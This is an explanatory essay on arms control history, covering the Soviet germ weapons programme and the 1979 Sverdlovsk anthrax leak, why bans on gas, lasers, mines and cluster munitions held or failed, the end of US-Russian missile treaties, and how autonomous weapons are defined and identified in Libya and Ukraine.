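The order also had a loophole that would complicate every later attempt at verification. Researchers could still study offensive germ warfare as far as they needed to plan defences, and an outsider inspecting a laboratory might not be able to tell this work from the early stages of a weapons programme. Some of Nixon's officials also disobeyed him. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had secretly kept a small quantity of toxins.

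### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate treaty on germ weapons in 1969. Until then diplomats had negotiated over chemical and biological weapons together, and the Soviet Union opposed splitting them until 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union then agreed on the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975. It now has nearly 190 members, which may not develop, make, store, acquire or transfer germ weapons.

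Leitenberg says the superpowers removed provisions for on-site checks and a ban on research from the British draft. Other historians think the draft offered much less, mainly a way for the United Nations to investigate complaints. Under the final treaty, a member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto.

Washington could accept this because it had already given up the weapons and lost nothing by signing. Moscow had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory. Compliance was also unusually hard to verify. The Convention allows members to keep dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective purposes, so an inspector who found some would have to judge what they were for. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon.

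### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971 the Central Committee, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved an expansion of this work. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a new, supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven factories were ready to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war with the United States.

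The Soviet germ weapons programme was the largest any country has had, but it did not threaten the United States as Soviet missiles did. Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for an intercontinental missile. The delivery systems the Soviet military did have could not reach any part of the continental United States except Alaska, so he thinks the targets would have been in Europe and China.

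### How outsiders traced the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city east of the Ural Mountains, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Rumours of an accident at a military site reached the West that autumn. American analysts then re-examined satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around an army laboratory called Compound 19, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001).

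The CIA asked Meselson to look at its evidence, and he was not persuaded. Soviet doctors presented the meat theory in the United States in 1988, and in 1989 Meselson told the Senate that the evidence supported it. He had some reason to distrust the intelligence agencies, because their claim that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia had not held up.

Meselson could not take a team to Sverdlovsk until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) relied on a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation, the names on gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies and interviews with relatives. The team then worked out where each victim had been in the first week of April 1979.

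- Of the 66 patients whose home and workplace they knew, 60 had lived, worked or attended army reserve classes in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city.
- Five of those 60 had been in the strip only for the reserve classes. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the reservists went home each evening, so they must have breathed in the spores during the day that week.
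- Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip on 2 April. It did so at no other time between the start of the classes and the first illnesses, and hardly ever during the rest of the month.
- Livestock died in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Bad meat could not have produced that pattern, and the team concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from Compound 19 on 2 April. People who had worked in the Soviet programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. Meselson and colleagues documented 66 deaths. Witnesses put the number at about 105, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

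The map showed where the anthrax came from but not why the army had it. Meselson's team estimated a small release, which could have come from the defensive research that the Convention allows. American weapons experts thought the release must have been far larger, which would point to a production plant. Outsiders needed people from inside the programme to settle the question.

### The defectors and the admission

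In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the organisation's size and purpose. Soviet leaders knew at once what he could reveal. That December they decided to keep saying that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was natural, according to Kremlin papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all of Moscow's claims that it had never had germ weapons, and the foreign ministry gave way the next day.

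The British and American ambassadors protested in May. By Leitenberg's count, American and British leaders and diplomats raised the programme as many as fifteen times over the next year or so. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the American secretary of state, "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg is certain from the Politburo papers that Mikhail Gorbachev knew this was false. Hoffman, however, finds Gorbachev's role before May 1990 unclear and shows that officials lied to him too.

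In December 1987 the same Soviet leadership had agreed to let American inspectors monitor a missile factory, but the missile treaty had not required it to confess to anything. By 1990, being honest about germ weapons would have meant admitting to fifteen years of violations, which gave it a reason to keep refusing openness. It let British and American experts visit some of the sites in January 1991, and they left more suspicious than they had arrived. Inspectors with regular access since 1975 might not have proved a violation, but they would probably have made the cover story much harder to maintain.

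Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. As Russia's president, he told President Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were right, and he said so publicly in May. He also ordered an end to the programme. Biopreparat's former deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, who now calls himself Ken Alibek, later described a programme larger than the Reagan administration had alleged.

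Britain and the United States said that the work was still going on that September despite Yeltsin's order, and pressed Russia into an agreement to open its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks on how to do this, which ended in 1996. Western aid programmes did get foreigners into the former Biopreparat sites, which had turned to civilian work, but three defence ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Russia again officially maintains that the Soviet Union had no offensive programme.

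### Why did Moscow cheat?

The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reviews the 900-page book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. It says that even the fullest history of the programme leaves this question open.

Soviet leaders may have cheated because they did not believe that Nixon had ended the American germ programme. From 1965 the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological work, and after November 1969 they used a double agent to suggest that the germ programme was continuing in secret. They stopped in 1971, before the treaty was signed. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think the deception may have strengthened a belief that the Soviets already held. But Leitenberg, who interviewed former officials and scientists, concludes that it did not influence the decision to cheat, and the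 Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it. Soviet intelligence also found no secret American sites in twenty years of searching. That should have weakened the suspicion, but the Soviet government was successfully hiding forty sites of its own, so it might not have been reassured.

The people who ran the Soviet programme had a more lasting motive, because their budgets and careers depended on it. Leitenberg attributes its survival to a small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the general staff and officials of the commission that managed the arms industry. Secrecy kept critics away, and they misled Gorbachev. Yeltsin promised to dismiss the officers in charge, but those officers kept their posts. Institutional interest is a better explanation than fear of the United States for why the work outlasted the Cold War, but it explains less well why Brezhnev's Central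 Committee approved the expansion in the first place.

Cheating was also easy, for the United States as much as for the Soviet Union. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, both faced a low chance of detection, but only the Soviet Union thought germ weapons were worth having. The lack of inspectors made the Soviet violation possible, but it doesn't explain why the Soviet Union wanted to cheat.

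Deterrence can hardly have been the purpose, because a government cannot deter anyone with a weapon it denies having. The standby factories suggest planners wanted the option of using germs in an all-out war.

### Why nobody has added inspectors since

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and factories and to accept visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed. American officials said the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose defence research and company secrets. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, emphasise the worry about company secrets, and Daley also cites disputes over export controls.

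The American objection had substance, because the trade-off between transparency and security is at its worst here. But it was also convenient, as became clear that September when the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built and tested mock germ weapons equipment to study the threat. The government considered this work defensive and therefore legal. Other governments had to take its word for that, though the United States would never have accepted the same assurance from Moscow.

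Members now send one another voluntary reports on their laboratories, which a support unit with a handful of staff collects. In 2022 they agreed to set up a working group to strengthen the Convention, and verification is one of its seven topics. Proposals since then have moved away from trying to prove that a country has no weapons. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) recommends combining remote monitoring with limited visits, and rating compliance on a scale instead of declaring each country guilty or innocent. A permanent body would make the assessments, and countries could appeal. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention, using AI for verification.

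The diplomats in Geneva have been drafting a more modest text. By the end of their August 2026 session, they had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5% of it, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This included almost all of the passage on verification, which lists what future discussions of verification might cover but does not provide for inspectors. The main new institutions would be one mechanism to review advances in science and another to promote international cooperation.

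The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### What governments allege today

The State Department (2025) discusses China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the Convention in its annual compliance report, and its charges vary in strength. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reports that the department says flatly that North Korea has a national offensive programme. The department has made a similar charge against Russia for several years. On China, it reports military research with potential weapons uses, some of it involving artificial intelligence, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Arms Control Association notes that China says it complies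 and has never had an active programme.

Outsiders can check very little of this. The State Department's 2005 list also included Cuba and Syria, which were absent in 2025. Their programmes could have ended, or the earlier suspicions could have been wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* argued in 2020 that the annual report offered little evidence. The government may be protecting its sources. Its record gives outsiders no good reason either to trust its claims or to dismiss them, since it was wrong about yellow rain and underestimated the Soviet programme.

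Russia in turn accuses the United States of developing germ weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. In 2022 it became the only member ever to lodge a formal complaint with the Security Council. The Council rejected its proposal for an investigation in November. The United Nations had said in March that it had no information about a violation, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant acknowledges.

Russian officials revived the charge in June 2026, after Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing American director of national intelligence, released documents about American funding for laboratories abroad. General Alexey Rtishchev argued that the microbes held in Ukraine did not match the country's current health problems, according to *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But public health and veterinary laboratories keep dangerous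 microbes to help them recognise outbreaks. Gabbard warned that many laboratories had worked with dangerous viruses under limited supervision, according to Últimas Noticias' *Demuestran que el Pentágono respaldó el desarrollo de armas biológicas en Ucrania*. Her warning was about safety and does not show that anyone was making a weapon.

In October 2026 the United States accused Russia of withholding details about the death of a worker from a plague research centre in Siberia, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). Washington cited Russia's international health obligations rather than the Convention, and no public evidence connects the death to weapons work. But as in 1979, other governments have no inspectors to send.

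### Possession and use

Pessimists can fairly cite the Soviet programme as their best case. Neither Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons nor Moscow's signing of the Biological Weapons Convention restrained the Soviet Union. It violated the Convention for at least seventeen years, and other countries learned the details mainly from insiders who defected. Iraq also built germ weapons after signing the Convention, although it did not ratify until 1991.

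People who emphasise restraint can reply that no state is known to have used germ weapons on a large scale in war since 1945, even though Japan had set a precedent in China during the Second World War. The closest thing to an exception is an anthrax epidemic that infected about 10,000 people in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, during the civil war of the late 1970s. Some investigators suspect the white government's forces of causing it. *The Rhodesian Anthrax Epidemic* sets out the case for a natural outbreak, pointing out that about 95% of the cases doctors saw were uncomplicated skin infections, while at Sverdlovsk far more victims had the disease in their lungs. That pattern makes an airborne attack unlikely, but somebody could still have deliberately infected cattle.

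The lack of large-scale use doesn't prove that the Convention works. The Soviet Union apparently meant its germs for a world war that never happened. Iraq had germ-filled bombs and missile warheads ready in 1991, but may have held back because its enemies had nuclear weapons. Afghanistan is a better test, because Soviet troops fought there for nine years against guerrillas who could not have retaliated in kind. Nobody has confirmed a germ attack there. Soviet commanders may have thought such an attack wrong, feared exposure or seen no advantage in a slow and unpredictable weapon. That last reason was also one of Nixon's for renouncing germ weapons, and it would not apply to a weapon that was fast and easy to control.

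Use is also easier to investigate than possession. Meselson's team proved where the Sverdlovsk anthrax came from using the victims' addresses and weather records, without interviewing anyone inside Compound 19. Some delegates in Geneva have begun to ask privately whether, if the present talks fail, governments should put their effort into the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans only the use of germ weapons.

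## Which weapons have states given up, and does the restraint last?

Nixon gave up germ weapons partly because his officials doubted they would be much use in a war. Scholars who have compared many weapons agree that whether a ban works depends most on how useful the weapon is, though they find that other factors also matter.

### What makes a weapon easier to ban

The law professor Sean Watts searched the history of weapons law for characteristics that make states more or less willing to accept limits, and settled on six. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes them.

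- Effectiveness: states resist limits on a weapon that works well, especially if it reaches targets that nothing else can.
- Novelty: the record is mixed, because states tried early on to regulate bombing from the air but resisted rules for submarines.
- Deployment: armed forces are reluctant to give up a weapon they already rely on.
- Medical compatibility: a ban is harder to get if army doctors can treat the wounds with their usual methods.
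- Disruptiveness: powerful states try to suppress weapons that threaten their position, but Watts thinks they rarely succeed.
- Notoriety: campaigns and public disgust make limits more likely.

Rebecca Crootof, another legal scholar, gives a similar list of eight factors, including whether the weapon is the only way to do something and whether the states that make and use it support the ban.

Watts drew his criteria from past cases, so naturally they fit those cases. A forecast is a better test, and Watts (2016) made one in *Autonomous weapons*. He thought states were unlikely to agree soon on a treaty specifically about autonomous weapons, mainly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be.

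Lamberth and Scharre ask whether states want to limit a weapon and whether they can make the limit work. States want a limit when the weapon's horror outweighs its military value. To make it work, they need a clear rule, such as "no gas," that their forces are able to obey, and a way to check whether others obey it. It also helps if few countries have to agree. The Soviet-American missile treaties were extremely complicated, but only two countries had to agree on them, and they covered peacetime arsenals rather than conduct in battle.

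### Eleven attempts at restraint

The value column in this table gives officials' views around the time they considered the limit. All the ratings are rough.

| Weapon or practice | Military value | Ease of checking | Fear of the other side's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets | High for Britain in colonial wars, low elsewhere | Easy, from wounds and captured ammunition | Some | Most armies gave them up |
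| Sinking merchant ships without warning | High | Easy | Weak for Germany | Restraint failed in both world wars |
| Bombing cities, to 1940 | High | Easy | Strong | Britain and Germany held back for less than a year |
| Poison gas, 1939–45 | Some | Easy once used | Strong | Mostly held back |
| Germ weapons | Low in Washington, higher in Moscow | Very hard | Some | The United States stopped and the Soviet Union cheated |
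| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Easier for factories than for bombs | Strong once rivals had them | Nine states have them, but none has used them in war since 1945 |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Low | Launches visible, payloads much less so | Strong | None known in orbit |
| Missile defence | Disputed | Fairly easy, from large radars and fixed sites | Strong | Limited from 1972 to 2002 |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Hard before use | Some | Ban has held so far |
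| Anti-personnel mines | Moderate, higher for states facing an invasion | Hard if a state hides its stocks | Weak | Most states gave them up, and five have left the treaty |
| Cluster munitions | High against massed forces | Hard if a state hides its stocks | Weak | Over 100 states gave them up, but the biggest powers did not |

Fear of the other side's response does not distinguish the cases where restraint lasted from those where it failed. That fear was strong for gas, missile defence and city bombing, but the three turned out differently. Ease of checking compliance does not distinguish them either. Bombed cities and sunken ships are easy to see, but the rules against such attacks collapsed.

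Another weakness of those two rules was that they tried to limit how forces used a valuable weapon without banning it. Bomber crews had to tell a military target from the houses around it, often at night. Submarine crews had to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it, which put them in danger. Germany accepted the submarine rule again in 1936, but on the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning because its commander mistook her for an armed ship. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, but did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the Americans had fought the same way in the Pacific.

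Lamberth and Scharre conclude that complete bans hold better in wartime than rules that allow some uses. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because states usually accept a complete ban only on a weapon they can do without, which may partly explain why such bans have a better record. For example, nobody in 1936 could have persuaded the naval powers to abolish submarines, as Britain had proposed.

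The submarine case also shows the limits of reciprocity. Germany had few merchant ships at sea that Britain could sink in return, so the threat of an equal response did little to restrain Germany. According to Lamberth and Scharre, James Morrow's study of 48 wars found that reciprocal violations were common, but also that treaties often helped enemies settle what restraint they expected of each other. In democracies, domestic institutions made governments somewhat more likely to keep a treaty after the enemy had broken it. These findings concern conduct in wars between states, so they cannot show whether a rival will secretly build a weapon in peacetime.

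### How campaigners won three bans

Blinding lasers are the usual example of a ban that came before the weapon. Sweden and Switzerland pressed for a ban from 1986, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The Red Cross compared the lasers to the gas of the First World War, which had blinded many soldiers. In early 1995, manufacturers advertised two kinds of laser that could be used against people, and governments began to take the danger more seriously. The Pentagon cancelled its own research that year, and members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted the ban in October.

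The ban on blinding lasers covers only those specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle an enemy temporarily. CNAS thinks the ban has succeeded partly because it is so narrow, since temporary dazzling has much the same effect in battle as permanent blinding.

Anti-personnel mines were much harder to ban because armies had used them in enormous numbers. Mines slow attackers and hold them where defenders can shoot them, so a small force can defend a long front. They also kill farmers and children for decades after the fighting ends. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus and could agree only on restrictions, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban outside the convention. In December 1997, 122 states signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa.

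Norway used the same method against cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. One cluster munition can replace dozens of ordinary bombs against a column of vehicles, but some of its small bombs fail to explode. Israel fired as many as 4.6 million of these small bombs into southern Lebanon in 2006, and the unexploded ones kept killing people after the war. Governments completed a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. CNAS thinks the success of the landmine treaty probably made this possible.

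The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel joined neither treaty. Crootof argues that a ban is hard to call successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. But Britain, France and Germany joined both, even though they had large stocks to destroy. Watts's criteria would have predicted resistance to a ban on either weapon, since both were effective and widely deployed, but the weapons' notoriety evidently mattered more to these governments.

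### Is low value judged before or after the ban?

Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons of little value. This risks being circular. If people decide that a weapon had little value because states gave it up, no case could count against the conclusion. A fair test has to use what officials thought of the weapon before they accepted or rejected the limit.

In 1899 governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Bombs dropped that way could not hit much. By 1907 airships and aeroplanes were improving, and France, Germany and Italy opposed renewing the ban. Britain supported renewal because it feared that aircraft would weaken its navy's position. The governments and the proposed rule were much the same as in 1899, and the main change was in what governments expected the weapon to do. An Italian airman dropped the first bombs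 from an aeroplane in 1911.

Expanding bullets fit that pattern less well, because the other governments that favoured banning them did not think they were useless. In the 1890s British soldiers complained that their new rifle made small wounds that often failed to stop an attacker. A factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began to make bullets that spread on impact. At the Hague conference of 1899, a British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, insisted that the army needed them for colonial wars, though not for wars in Europe. Britain accepted the ban in 1907 out of concern for its reputation, although some of its officers still wanted the bullets. Other governments had been keen on the ban partly because they expected it to hurt mainly Britain.

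Gas and cluster munitions also suggest that states can give up useful weapons. CNAS, which gives a longer version of Lamberth and Scharre's argument, warns against assuming that such bans are impossible. It points out that even the threat of gas makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which slows them down and makes their aim worse. Britain agreed to give up cluster munitions only five years after using them in Iraq.

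The conclusion is more accurate if a weapon's "value" means how much worse off a state would be with only its other weapons. Britain could replace cluster bombs with other munitions, including precise ones. States that gave up anti-personnel mines could keep anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by hand. Crootof similarly asks whether a weapon is the only means of doing something. Planners can compare weapons before any ban, so this version of the conclusion is not circular. It also gives the pessimists more support than the original, since a decisive weapon would have no good substitute.

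### Weapons that nobody built

Comparisons of treaties leave out weapons that states considered and dropped without ever negotiating over them. Matthijs Maas lists many of these in Verfassungsblog and argues that people underestimate how often states hold back, because they remember the dreadful new weapons that treaties failed to stop and pay little attention to those that states never built.

The obvious objection is that many of the abandoned weapons were simply bad ones. Several of Maas's best-known examples bear it out.

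- Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb would have been too heavy to deliver. The most efficient nuclear weapons yield roughly six kilotons per kilogram, so the bomb would have weighed about 1,700 tonnes.
- Nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect the crew and would have spread radioactive material if they crashed. The United States spent about $1 billion on the idea before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961, by which time long-range missiles could do the job.
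- Radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, used material that was dangerous to handle and lost its strength in storage. States dropped them even though an attempt to ban them by treaty failed.

Weather weapons are a better example for Maas's argument. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the rainy season and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. Nobody could show how much extra rain fell, so the military lost little by stopping. But press reports and Senate pressure preceded the 1977 treaty banning such methods, and states would not have needed a treaty to give up a weapon just because it worked poorly.

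Maas accepts that some projects ended because officials thought they would not work or would cost too much. In other cases, he finds that the main cause was institutional infighting or diplomatic bargaining, and in a few, that officials worried about the risks, treaty commitments or public opinion. Causes other than technical failure can therefore help stop a weapon, but we can't tell from these cases how often they were enough on their own.

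There is also a bias opposite to the one Maas describes, because successful cheating, like the Soviet germ programme in its early years, leaves as little trace as a cancelled project. Weapons designers also produce far more ideas than any country could afford to build, so counting each rejected idea as restraint would make restraint look common even among states that raced to build every weapon they thought worthwhile. Nobody has a complete list of cases of restraint or of cheating, so a percentage based on the known cases would mean little.

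Some abandoned weapons come back. The United States worked on a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which could have flown for a very long time, but cancelled it in 1964. Russia announced a missile of this kind, the Burevestnik, in 2018, and said in October 2025 that one had flown 14,000 kilometres. Maas's list also includes Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan to put missile interceptors in orbit, which ended in 1993. President Trump ordered work on a missile shield with orbital interceptors in January 2025. The cancellations delayed both weapons by decades.

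### How the missile treaties ended

Agreed limits can also end, as did the one on missile defence, which was among the longest-lived. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each superpower to defend only two areas, soon reduced to one, because if one side could shoot down missiles, the other would probably build more. The United States closed its single site in 1976, a few months after finishing it, because it was expensive and gave little protection.

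President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002. He argued that it prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and against hostile states that had a few missiles. Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, which would have cut long-range nuclear forces but had never taken effect. When President Putin presented the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, in 2018, he described it as an answer to American missile defences.

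The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty lasted from 1988 to 2019. The United States withdrew, saying Russia had built a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which was never a party to the treaty, had built large numbers of missiles in the same range. The United States tested a previously banned missile less than three weeks after leaving. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did, and in August 2025 announced that it no longer felt bound by that promise.

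New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It let each side deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

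The United States and Russia reportedly reached an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a new agreement (Lewis and Stein 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Russia also offered to keep New START's warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. Moscow says it received no answer (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). At the end of September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

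The main dispute is over who should take part. Trump wants China included, and China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. Russia wants to count British and French weapons. France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

Restraint may continue after a treaty ends, but it becomes harder to verify. The United States or Russia could add warheads to missiles it already has, which would be quicker than building new ones. Satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, and New START's inspectors used to check this. Each government now has to rely on its own intelligence and may assume that the other has added warheads.

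All three treaties had only two principal parties. Lamberth and Scharre count this as an advantage, and it did make agreement easier, but a small membership may also make a limit harder to keep when other countries become more important. The Bush administration left the ABM Treaty because of threats from elsewhere, Chinese missiles weakened American support for the INF Treaty, and the dispute over China stands in the way of a successor to New START.

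### Russia's neighbours take back mines

The landmine treaty has many members but few of the strongest military powers. No state had left it until Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did in December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026, and Poland on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five cited the threat from Russia. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty, in March 2025, for similar reasons.

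Finland is the most useful case because it has reversed its policy twice. It stayed out of the landmine ban treaty for years because of its long border with Russia, then joined in 2012 and destroyed its mines. It now plans to buy a million new ones for about €100 million, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*. Some will be set off by tripwires and others by being stepped on, much like the mines it destroyed.

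Finland now expects anti-personnel mines to be more useful than it did in 2012, though they are no less cruel and no easier to check for. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by Anna Savolainen for the Swedish defence agency FOI, attributes the reversal mainly to a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics after the fighting in Ukraine. It also cites political shifts in Finland and the United States, and Finland's population and economy. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the Finnish army's inspector of engineering, says the trench war in Ukraine showed that mines are "still effective", according to Malay Mail's *In Finland's forests, soldiers re-learn how to lay anti-personnel mines* (2026).

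Finland's decision to give up its ban on mines is good evidence for Lamberth and Scharre's argument. The evidence is not circular, because Finnish officials said before giving up the ban that mines had become more valuable. The case also shows that a weapon's value depends on who might attack.

Norway also borders Russia but has kept the landmine ban, although its border is short and remote, and it has long campaigned for such treaties. Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict. About 162 states remain members, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, which summarises the annual report of Landmine Monitor, a campaign research group. Many of them are unlikely to be invaded, so keeping the ban is easier for them than it was for Finland.

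The Mine Ban Treaty has not stopped Ukraine, a member defending itself against Russia, from making and laying new mines, including some that were 3D-printed and dropped from drones. Members can normally leave with six months' notice, but not while they are at war. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty until the war ends, but Global Rift reports that Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. Russia, which never joined, has used mines extensively. Worldwide, mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Civilians made up 84% of the victims Landmine Monitor could identify as civilian or military.

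The treaty banning anti-personnel mines still affects the states that have left it. Finland had no stocks when it withdrew, and Mikkonen says too few foreign sellers remain to supply what it needs. Finland hopes to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and to have domestic production running by 2028. Because the treaty has closed so much of the market, Finland faces a delay of two years or more between deciding to acquire mines and having them.

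The withdrawals also make it harder for allies to work together. Sweden, Finland's NATO ally, still belongs to the treaty and interprets it strictly. Its troops cannot plan or carry out operations that involve Finnish mines, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026).

ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona* (2026) reports that Poland plans to buy 14.7 million mines, which would give it one of the world's largest stocks. In October, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines asked other governments to persuade Poland and Finland not to make or use them. Neither country says it will lay mines along its border in peacetime. Poland would lay them if it faced a threat, and Mikkonen hopes the Finnish government would make that decision about six months before any fighting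 began. He does not want mines that disable themselves after a few months, because a war could last longer.

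## Are militaries holding back from autonomous weapons?

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon system, its sensors and software select what to attack and carry out the attack. That person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as A News explains. A landmine also explodes without anyone deciding at that moment to attack, but an autonomous weapon can search for its target.

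Armed forces have used autonomous weapons for more than forty years, and several are now spending heavily on better ones. Any restraint they show is mostly about whether a person must approve each strike.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A weapon is not autonomous just because it flies without a pilot or contains AI. What matters is who or what selects the target.

| System | How it selects a target | Autonomous weapon? |
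|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot chooses through a camera | No |
| Software that recommends targets | The software suggests and a person approves | No |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The pilot marks the target, and software steers the last stretch | No |
| Ship defence gun in automatic mode, such as the American Phalanx | Software fires at fast incoming objects on its radar, and sailors can stop it | Yes, under supervision |
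| Loitering anti-radar munition, such as the Israeli Harpy | It circles over an area and dives on an enemy radar that it detects | Yes |
| Self-targeting drone | Software looks through a camera for objects it has learned to recognise | Yes |

The Phalanx has defended American ships since 1980, and Israel has exported the Harpy since the 1990s. Both attack targets that few civilian objects resemble. A self-targeting drone may look for trucks or people, and it can much more easily mistake civilian ones for military targets.

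Software that recommends targets falls outside the definition, even if people rely on it heavily. In 2024 +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers in Gaza sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target suggested by a program called Lavender. The Israeli military said its analysts check targets independently. Sky News Arabia points out that approval can become a formality if the officer lacks time or separate information. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore proposes widening the definition to cover the software that selects targets and decides when to strike, whichever weapon then fires.

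### How can anyone tell that no person approved a strike?

A drone that selects its own target does the same damage as one that a pilot steers, so to tell which kind was used, investigators have to rely on wreckage, recordings or the word of the people who launched it.

The first claim to draw wide attention concerned Libya. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with the Tripoli government had hunted down retreating troops in 2020, using drones and weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter. The panel called these lethal autonomous weapons, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. But it gave no evidence of how operators had set the Kargu-2 during the fighting, and did not say clearly that one had killed anybody. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone cannot attack until an operator presses a button. Although the report is good evidence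 that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, it is weak evidence that the drone chose its own targets.

The evidence for a Ukrainian test of autonomous drones is an account by someone involved, the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi. He told journalists that about two years earlier, Ukrainian forces had launched ten quadcopters in a "Terminator" mode near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, according to 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news channel that summarises reports in New Scientist and Ars Technica. The drones had no link to anyone and were meant to destroy whatever they found in a set area. Piloted drones sent afterwards found dead Russian soldiers and a wrecked truck. If this account is right, nobody could have approved the strikes. But nobody has released a video, and other weapons could have caused the damage.

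The strongest evidence so far comes from a Russian drone strike in July 2026 that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, investigators found Nvidia minicomputers but no communication antennas in the debris of this and other attacks in the region. Russia cannot buy these computers directly but can get them through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*).

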